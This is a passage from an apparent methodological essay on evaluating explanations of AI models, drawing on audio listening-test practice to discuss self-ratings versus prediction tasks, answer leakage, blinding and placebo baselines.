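| Purpose | Broadcast sound with barely audible flaws | Broadcast and internet sound with obvious flaws | Telephone speech |
| Listeners | Experts | Experienced | Untrained |
| Reference | Open and hidden | Open and hidden | None, or hidden only |
| Standard anchors | None | Low and mid | None |
| Replays | Unlimited | Unlimited | None |
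| Scale | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5 |

Psytechnics describes P.800 tests as fast, cheap and able to cover many conditions, but says the MOS varies because nothing anchors it. Language adds to the variation, since "excellent" and its translations may not mean quite the same thing. The term "MOS" is also ambiguous, so the ITU has a separate standard, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*, to distinguish listening scores from talking or conversation scores, and scores given by people from those estimated by a computer model.

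Most ratings of explanations are made without a reference or anchors, so they resemble a MOS more than a MUSHRA grade, even when researchers collected them with webMUSHRA. The ITU complains that people often misuse the name MUSHRA for tests of this kind.

Laboratory tests are expensive, so many researchers now recruit listeners online. The ITU first published a standard for this, P.808, in June 2018, and the current edition is *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). Participants rate speech on their own devices, at home or elsewhere. The experimenter has much less control than under BS.1116, which specifies even the floor area of the listening room and the noise from its air conditioning. However, the test can quickly reach many different people in their normal listening conditions. ITU presents such tests as a complement to laboratory work.

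An ITU technical report (2018) adds that researchers can't simply move a laboratory test online, and should design online experiments differently. The example in P.808 includes separate qualification and training jobs.

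## What should participants be asked to do?

If a listener gives a codec 60 out of 100, nobody can prove the listener wrong, because the grade is a record of what the listener perceived. But understanding is an ability, and people can be wrong about their own abilities. Someone who has studied the explanations of a loan model may feel sure that it ignores an applicant's gender. A researcher can check this by changing the gender on some applications and running the model again.

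Random order, practice sessions, critical items and hidden labels carry over from listening tests, because they protect a person's judgement from influences other than the thing under study, whether that judgement is a grade or a prediction. Questions with known answers should replace the 0 to 100 quality scale, because ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Listeners already answer a question with a known answer in every BS.1116 trial, where they have to identify which sound is the hidden reference.

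Several experiments suggest that people who feel informed often are not. A questionnaire that asks participants how informed they feel is therefore probably a poor substitute for a test, even though it is easier to run.

### Feeling informed and being informed

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

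People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). A later calculation from their data found that ratings dropped by about half a standard deviation. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total (*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024).

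The cause of the drop is less certain. The usual account is that trying to explain a zipper makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who had tried to explain a zipper also said they knew less about how snow forms. The question may also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. On either account, a person's self-rating can change while their knowledge stays the same.

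Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion with explanations of an AI model that predicted a borrower's risk of defaulting on a loan. Participants saw a table of loan requests in which red shading marked the details that raised the predicted risk and blue shading marked those that lowered it. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

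| Average self-rating after... | With moderator | Without moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves higher after seeing the explanations, but after seeing their test results they rated themselves lower than they had before any explanation. They had answered 2.66 of 8 questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 1.86. Taking the test did not by itself lower the ratings in either group, so people apparently could not tell that their predictions were wrong until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone's predictions before the explanations appeared, so their study does not measure uplift, but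 it does show that a rating taken straight after an explanation, which is when most researchers ask for one, can be too high.

### Do ratings predict accuracy?

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal collected ratings and predictions from the same people. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After excluding three and testing ten a second time with different material, they had 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The study used one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

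Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or details that mattered most, with a weight for each. Anchor, which is unrelated to the anchors in listening tests, gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar known case. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The composite combines all four.

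In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for a changed version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half of the forward simulation items, so a participant who gave the true answer each time would score 50%.

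The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants predicted its output for a version that replaced "Pretty much sucks" with "Mostly just bothers". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, which suggested that the output would stay positive, as it did. Of six predictions by people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, three were correct before they saw the explanation and five were correct after.

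Participants also rated how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives uplift in percentage points for both kinds of test combined.

| Method | Uplift, reviews | Rating, reviews | Uplift, income | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
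| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only the uplift for LIME on the income data is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, the prototype method also had a significant uplift of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. In total, two of the 20 estimates are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are around 9 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

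On the income data, the composite had the second-highest rating and almost no uplift. But with margins this wide, the comparison between methods is weak evidence about whether ratings are a good guide. Hase and Bansal therefore also checked whether participants who rated an explanation highly in the counterfactual test were more likely to predict correctly with its help. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income data. They found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but these ranges are also consistent with a modest relationship. Baer and colleagues found a relationship only in the group whose heatmaps were always correct, so a researcher who doesn't yet know whether an explanation is correct can't rely on it.

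### What do preferences reward?

Many developers of language models ask people to choose between two responses instead of rating each one. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) examined what drives these choices when the responses contain step-by-step reasoning. They used existing human preferences on about 1,450 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic. Three language models scored the reasoning on 12 attributes, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They then trained a program to predict the preferred response from the scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

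Factual correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Faithfulness to the model's computation, or to the evidence provided, was among the top five in only one of eight analyses. This may be partly because the scorers, like the PASTA raters, could not see how the model worked. The people had also chosen between whole responses, so some probably cared more about the answer than the reasoning. But someone who wants a correct solution to a mathematics problem has good reason to prefer correct and complete reasoning, whether or not the model used it. We can learn about the quality of the solution from their preference, but little about whether they could predict the model.

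### When satisfaction or trust is the aim

Sometimes the goal of an explanation is satisfaction or trust rather than understanding. A company may only want customers to be satisfied with the reasons it gives them, and a doctor who distrusts a good diagnostic system will not benefit from it. Satisfaction is a perception, like audio quality, so a rating is the right way to measure it, and researchers could even use the MUSHRA scale. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studied perceptions among 128 participants and found that adding explanations written by a language model to charts about AI models raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. These results are good evidence of how people felt, but they don't show that people understood the models better.

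Trust is a harder case because it can be misplaced. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. It cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. A higher trust rating is therefore an improvement only if the system's record justifies it, which researchers have to check.

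Buçinca and colleagues tested this with photographs of meals. Participants decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and some of these also saw two kinds of explanation in turn: four similar plates with known fat content, or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants without the AI were correct 46% of the time, those with its advice alone 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%.

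| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Participants trusted and preferred the AI with ingredient lists, but they caught fewer of its mistakes than with the other design. A developer who chose between the two designs by asking users which they trusted would have picked the one that left more errors uncorrected. Trust ratings were a poor measure even of whether people trusted the AI at the right moments.

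### Comparing the tasks

A second experiment by the same researchers also counts against prediction tasks. Another 183 people saw the meals with their true fat content and predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. They were 64% correct with either kind of explanation, so the prediction task did not reveal the difference that had appeared when people made their own decisions. Their preferences were also reversed, with 62% favouring similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it when it takes too much effort.

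This particular prediction task was partly at fault. Participants knew the true answer and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have scored about 75%, better than the average participant. Hase and Bansal avoided this by balancing their items. The study also had no condition without explanations, so the 64% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Still, the general objection is sound, because a prediction task can show that information reaches people who pay attention, but not that they will pay attention at work.

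Every task leaves something open, and the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Participants can predict the model's output for an input | Whether they know the reason |
| Counterfactual simulation | Participants know whether certain changes matter to the model | How the model responds to other kinds of change |
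| Finding a planted fault | The explanation exposes that kind of fault | Whether it exposes faults that arise by accident |
| Stating the rule | Participants can put the model's reasons into words | Whether those who fail lack the knowledge or only the words |
| Deciding with the model's help | People decide better with the explanation | Whether they decide better because they understand the model |

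Forward simulation is easy to score, but it can become a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult while predicting. Counterfactual simulation avoids this by keeping the explanation on the screen. But the changed inputs can be unnatural if a program writes them. One of the changed reviews described a film as "vibrant with devoid events".

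A researcher might test whether people can find a planted fault by training an image classifier to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark, then asking participants whether anything is wrong with the classifier. Finding faults is close to the reason many people want explanations. The test also needs models without a planted fault, mixed in at random like the hidden reference in a listening test, because otherwise a participant who reported a fault every time would get a perfect score. The AI's mistakes in the meal experiment were a mild version of a planted fault, because the researchers had fixed in advance which questions it would get wrong.

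Asking participants to state the rule can reveal a wrong idea that happens to produce correct predictions, as it did for some of Baer and colleagues' participants. It is best to ask after the other tasks, because talking during them may change how people use the explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making decisions about meals, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made them study the explanations more carefully.

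Decision tasks are closest to real use, but an explanation can improve people's decisions without teaching them anything about the model. For example, a list of ingredients helps a person estimate the fat on a plate even if they learn nothing about how the AI works. Counterfactual simulation is therefore the better main task for testing whether an explanation informs people about a model. Testing whether the explanation helps them at work requires a decision task as well.

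### When the explanation gives away the answer

A simulation task fails if participants can read the answer off the explanation. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive, with the explanation "This review is positive because the critic enjoyed the acting." Anyone asked to predict the output for that review will say "positive", whether or not the acting influenced the model. Researchers call this answer leakage or label leakage. It affects heatmaps and lists of weights as well as sentences. For example, LIME explanations often include the model's predicted probability.

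Leakage also inflates ratings. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. A natural explanation usually mentions what it explains, so leaking is not a defect in itself. The researchers estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. But a leaking explanation raises prediction accuracy even if the rest of it is worthless.

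The simplest remedy is to test people on inputs other than the ones explained. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants saw explanations only for the 16 practice examples. In counterfactual simulation, participants already know the original output and have to predict the output for a changed input, so the explanation may state the original output. This test works only if the output changes often enough. Hase and Bansal made it change for half of the items so that always repeating the original output would be correct 50% of the time.

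If researchers have to test the explained inputs themselves, they can adjust the score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the simulator, and had it predict each output three times: from the input alone, from the input and explanation together, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. They then calculated uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the plain average:

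leakage-adjusted score = (uplift for leaking explanations + uplift for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, an uplift of 25 points. On the other 20, it falls from 60% to 55%, an uplift of −5. Overall accuracy rises 19 points, from 72% to 91%, but the leakage-adjusted score is the mean of the two groups' uplifts, (25 − 5) / 2 = 10.

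Adjusting for leakage can change which explanations look best. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations that people had written. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

The score has drawbacks for studies with human participants. It weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, so a few non-leaking explanations can determine half of the result. If 97% of explanations leak, a test with 200 items has only six in the non-leaking group. The method also needs three predictions per item, and the same person can't make all three without remembering the earlier ones. When three of the researchers made the simulator's predictions themselves to check it, 600 items required 1,800 responses. Testing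 with changed inputs is usually more practical.

Even changing the inputs does not remove every shortcut, because an explanation can help people work out the correct answer to a new question without telling them anything specific to the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this with a language model as the predictor. When the predictor was given Llama's step-by-step reasoning, it exactly matched Llama's answers 24.0 percentage points more often. The same reasoning also helped it match the answers of two other models, by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage and the questions, which would help in predicting any competent model.

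## Who should be kept from knowing what?

When Sean Olive joined the audio company Harman International, his job was to introduce double-blind listening tests, in which neither the listener nor the person running the test knows which product is playing. Olive recalls in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* (2009) that some marketing, sales and engineering staff objected because they believed their training kept them from being influenced by seeing a product. No published study had tested that belief, so he and his colleague Floyd Toole ran an experiment.

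### Loudspeakers with and without a screen

In *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, Toole and Olive (1994) had 40 Harman employees rate four loudspeakers on a 10-point preference scale. Loudspeakers G and D were large, expensive Harman models with the same parts but slightly different tuning. T was a competitor's expensive model that reviewers admired. The researchers included S, a tiny, cheap plastic Harman system, as an "honesty" check because it had sounded much better in earlier tests than its price suggested.

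Twenty-five of the employees listened with the loudspeakers behind an opaque cloth screen. The other 15 could see the loudspeakers and learned the brand, model and price of each before the test. Everyone heard four pieces of music at matched loudness, then heard them again after the loudspeakers had changed places.

Listeners who couldn't see the loudspeakers slightly preferred S to T, while those who could see them preferred T. Seeing the loudspeakers also made people less responsive to real differences in sound. A loudspeaker sounds different in different parts of a room, and moving the loudspeakers changed the blind listeners' ratings considerably but hardly changed the sighted listeners' ratings. Seeing the products swayed experienced and inexperienced listeners about equally.

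In a second experiment, four experienced listeners took the test blind and then sighted, from the same seats. When they could see the loudspeakers, they rated G and D about 1.5 points higher, which is roughly what the scale defines as a moderate preference. They also rated T slightly higher and S slightly lower. This is weak evidence because there were only four listeners and they all did the blind test first, but the result agrees with the larger experiment. Toole and Olive concluded that knowing the product changed the ratings about as much as any physical factor they examined, including the differences between the loudspeakers. They add that all four loudspeakers were good, and that the strength of the bias would be different if the products differed more in quality.

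Harman had tuned G for German tastes and D for northern European ones, but listeners in the blind tests heard so little difference that the company replaced both with a single model.

Explanation methods can be as closely matched as these loudspeakers. In Hase and Bansal's study, most of the uplifts were smaller than their margins of error, so a modest bias could have determined which method scored highest.

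### Where knowledge can bias a study of explanations

Participants can often guess which explanation the researchers made, and many will want to be kind about it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this tendency in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. People preferred the interviewer's version even when it was obviously worse.

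An online study probably puts less pressure on people than an interview does, but in either case researchers can easily reduce it by giving the methods neutral labels and not mentioning that one of them is their own. The labels should come without other clues. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares versions of the sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into features. Two language models judged 75 features labeled F01 to F75. They were not told which version a feature came from, or how often it was active, which might have hinted at the version. The same labels would work for human judges.

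Researchers can also measure the bias. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock had 48 people compare pairs of prototypes, including AI chatbots, that looked different but worked identically. A study of explanations could show people the same explanation under two names, so that any consistent difference in the ratings would have to come from the names.

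Questions with known answers give some protection, because participants can't please the researcher just by moving a slider. But participants who know they have the new method may try harder, which would inflate the uplift.

An experimenter who knows a participant's condition can influence the result without meaning to, for example by explaining the task more patiently or nodding at a correct answer. The ITU therefore defines a double-blind test as one that allows no uncontrolled interactions between the experimenter and the test. Software can prevent most of these interactions if it assigns the conditions, shows everyone the same written instructions and records the answers. If someone has to be in the room to help, they should sit where they can't see the participant's screen.

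Authors who choose their own examples know which ones make the method look good. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's work on internal features with a public model, Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but found that the effect of strengthening a feature depended heavily on the layer, the amount of strengthening and the context. In their view, the approach gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

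The remedy is to choose the items at random. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, tested explanations of 100 randomly selected neurons from each of two models. Researchers who want critical items can still write down what counts as a surprising output, find all the inputs that produce one, and then draw from those inputs at random.

Someone has to code free-text answers, or sort them into categories. In a study like the one by Baer and colleagues, a coder decides whether a participant's description names the right pattern. A coder who knows that the participant saw a good explanation may be more willing to accept a vague answer. Researchers should therefore remove the group names, mix the answers together and have two people code them separately. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers similarly rated interpretations of 40 features without knowing each other's ratings or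 the scores that the system had assigned. If an answer reveals the participant's group, perhaps by mentioning "the red part", someone other than the coders can cut those words first.

Whoever analyses the data also makes choices, such as how to treat people who ran out of time, and may be tempted to keep the choice that favours their own method. A colleague can prevent this by shuffling the condition labels so the file no longer contains any real difference between conditions. The analyst writes and checks the whole analysis on the shuffled file, then runs it once with the true labels. This would also have stopped Parekh and colleagues from testing each difference only in the direction the ratings already favoured, because they would not have known that direction.

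### Blinded ratings of internal features

Interpretability researchers have used some of these safeguards for several years. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons. Two Google DeepMind papers, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), compared newer types of autoencoder. In all three studies, people looked at text that activated a feature and judged whether they could make sense of the feature.

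| Study | Raters | Material | What the raters did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 1, an author | 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons | Presumably, which were features and which were neurons |
| *Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 for one model, 7 for another | 342 features | The autoencoder, the layer and usually the part of the layer |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 5 | 405 features | Presumably the same, since the procedure closely followed the earlier one |

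Anthropic's rater, Adam Jermyn, gave the median feature range 12 points out of 14 and the median neuron 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and automated tests in the same paper also favoured the features. Still, Jermyn had helped to write the scoring rules and knew what the team hoped to find. He could probably also guess whether he was rating a feature or a neuron, because neurons often respond to a jumble of unrelated text.

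Jermyn scored a random set of features, but the researchers had first excluded 460 of the 4,096 because they were never or almost never active. Few of the rarely active ones made sense to anyone. The result therefore applies to the remaining 89%, and the word "random" would mislead readers if the paper did not report the exclusions.

The comparison in the Gated paper was much closer. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new autoencoder's features scored 0.13 higher on average than the old one's, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A slight preference among the raters could have produced a difference of this size, so it mattered that they did not know which autoencoder was which. The paper reports one lapse, when a software problem led the raters to assess features from one part of the second model separately, so they knew which part these came from. This did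 not reveal the autoencoder and probably did little harm. In *Jumping Ahead*, the raters found features from three types of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

In a more recent example, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of generating images that show what a feature of an image model responds to. MACO adjusts the pixels directly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce suitable pictures. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, uses the feature's activation to steer an image generator.

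The researchers called their test a blinded pilot study. They randomly chose 100 features that could activate strongly, and arranged four images from each method in a grid. Four people and two language models described what the images in each grid had in common, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly they could see it. The raters did not see the method's name or the feature's number.

| Average rating | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
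|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, although Person 1 put it only 0.13 points ahead of MACO. The human averages in the paper's summary (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match the scores of only the first three people. With the fourth person included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, so EnergyDPS still leads but the other two methods swap ranks.

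The blinding is weak because the images themselves can reveal the method. MACO's images often contain fine, unnatural patterns, while EnergyDPS is designed to produce images that look like photographs. Anyone who knows the methods could tell them apart without a label, and even a newcomer would soon notice the styles. Person 3 must have given MACO the lowest mark for at least 98 of the 100 features. This person may have seen nothing in the images, or may have learned to dismiss the style. The scoring rules add to the problem by rewarding "visually informative images" as well as a clear shared concept.

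None of the raters in these four studies had to predict what the model would do, either. Zhou and colleagues measured how similar the raters' descriptions were, but six people can agree on a wrong description. Blinding makes such ratings a fairer measure of plausibility. To find out whether the images inform anyone, the researchers could have asked each rater which of several new photographs would activate the feature.

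### What cannot be hidden

A comparison between explanation formats can't be fully blind, because participants can see whether they received a heatmap or a sentence, and those in a control group know if they received neither. In a listening test, by contrast, the original and the codec's version come out of the same loudspeaker, so a listener can tell them apart only by a difference in sound, which is what the test is meant to measure.

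The researchers can still hide the hypothesis. They can tell participants that the study is about how well people predict an AI's answers, without saying that they expect sentences to beat heatmaps. In a between-participants design, participants don't need to know that other formats exist. The task can also help. Raters in *Beyond Top Activations* marked which of 15 inputs contained the concept that an explanation described. They never had to say whether the explanation was good, so they had little opportunity to favour one.

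An explanation's source is just as easy to hide. Participants don't need to know whether it came from the authors, a competitor or another person, or whether it is a placebo with no information about the model.

When methods share a format, researchers can present their explanations in the same style, with the same colours for all heatmaps and the same typeface for all sentences. But they should be careful about changing anything that carries information. If one method produces longer explanations because it includes more detail, cutting them to a standard length would change the method under test.

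Researchers should check whether the information they hid stayed hidden. At the end of the study, they can ask participants what they think the study was meant to show and which explanation they think the researchers made. If participants guess correctly more often than expected by chance, the researchers should report that result.

Outside a study, people usually know where an explanation comes from, and this may affect how they use it. Olive accepts that sighted tests are useful for learning how brand, price and design influence buyers. Researchers could likewise run a second test in which new participants are told the source, and compare the results with the blind test to see how much difference knowing the source makes.

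## What should explanations be compared with?

Blinding makes a comparison fair, but researchers still have to decide what to compare an explanation with. Suppose an explanation raises participants' accuracy from 60% to 68%. Researchers still wouldn't know whether a sentence with no information would have helped as much, or whether a perfect explanation would have raised accuracy to 70% or 95%. Audio engineers handle a similar problem with anchors, and tests of explanations need them at both ends of the range.

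### What makes a good anchor

A codec's MUSHRA grade of 60 is easier to interpret if the same listeners gave 20 to the low anchor, which sounds like an old telephone call. The codec then sounds much better than the anchor but well short of the original recording. Suitable anchors also make listeners use the scale more consistently, but they can influence the other grades.

An attachment to the standard sets out how a better anchor than today's low-pass filters would behave. According to ITU:

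- Listeners should find it more similar to the systems under test, even if they then take longer to judge it.
- Its flaws should depend little on the excerpt.
- The low and mid anchors should receive grades about 20 to 30 points apart.
- Listeners should spread the systems over more of the scale and distinguish better between middling ones.
- The systems should keep much the same order as with the standard anchors.

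A prediction test relies less on anchors to give its scale meaning, because 50% accuracy on balanced yes/no questions means guessing in any laboratory. The other requirements from listening tests still apply. An anchor should have the same format as the explanations under test and roughly the same length, or participants may dismiss it on sight. It should also be about equally uninformative on every item. A heatmap taken from another photograph can fail to meet this requirement, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the heatmap will sometimes highlight the right area by chance. The low and high anchors should lead to clearly different accuracies, because otherwise there is little room to place a method between them.

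### Four low anchors

| Low anchor | What it means if the real explanation does better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | People predict better with the explanation than without it | The gain may come from extra time or effort |
| Placebo | The content of the explanation helps | Information can slip into the placebo |
| Explanation of another item | The content fits this particular item | It can mislead people |
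| Explanation of a randomised model | The content depends on what the model learned | It may still mark useful parts of the input |

These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose accuracy is 60% with no explanation, 63% with a placebo, 52% with another item's explanation and 68% with the real one. The real explanation improves accuracy by 8 points over no explanation, but the placebo improves it by 3, so probably only 5 of the 8 points come from the explanation's content. The real explanation beats the other item's explanation by 16 points, but half of that gap exists because the wrong explanation lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%. A researcher who reported only the 16-point gap would make the explanation look twice as useful as it is.

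For this reason, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, distinguish random, misleading and false explanations from placebos, and consider these explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. They are still worth including alongside a condition with no explanation, because comparing the two shows whether they did any harm.

The randomised model is a useful comparison mainly for heatmaps, many of which hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. If participants predict the trained model's outputs equally well with heatmaps from either model, whatever helped them came from the photograph.

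### What placebos do to people

The idea of an empty explanation goes back to an experiment at a university copying machine in New York, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a reason in form only ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

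| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Big | 6 of 25 agreed | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a big favour, it made no difference, presumably because people then listened to what the experimenter said. The groups were small, and about five people account for the whole effect of the empty reason. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts more than 1,500 citations of the study, including uncritical ones in applied journals. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people were less willing to comply when given some kinds of reason than others, which suggests that they pay some attention to content.

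Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw that the app used the details to calculate her calorie needs, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

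| Median answer, from 1 to 5 | None | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanations made its workings more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |

For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Ten people per group is too few for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the results for significance. People in the placebo group read that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than to the presence of an explanation. A placebo should therefore not include claims about how good the system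 is unless every group sees them.

Poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Because a placebo explanation may raise or lower trust, researchers have to measure its effect before they can correct for it.

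Trust is a perception, but a placebo should have much less influence on answers that can be right or wrong. Shymanski and colleagues tested this by asking 189 people to pick the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension. An online calculator supplied the correct answers. In ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the best age after answering. One group of 63 got nothing more. A second group also got a placebo explanation that repeated what they could already see, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got a usable reason, such as that the person has a long lifespan and should wait for higher monthly payments. All three groups then answered ten test scenarios without explanations.

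| | None | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The placebo did not help, but participants were about as satisfied with the AI agent that gave placebos as with the one that gave real explanations. A satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference between the two.

The choice of baseline also affected the main result. Real explanations reduced the error by a statistically significant 0.53 years compared with the placebo, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, which was not significant. They significantly increased a second measure, bonus pay for accurate answers, compared with both baselines. The placebo group may have done slightly worse than the group without explanations by chance, or because reading empty text took up some of their seven and a half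 minutes of practice. Eiband and colleagues recommend using a placebo as a baseline, possibly alongside a condition with no explanation. The pension results are a good reason to always include both.

### Why a test also needs a high anchor

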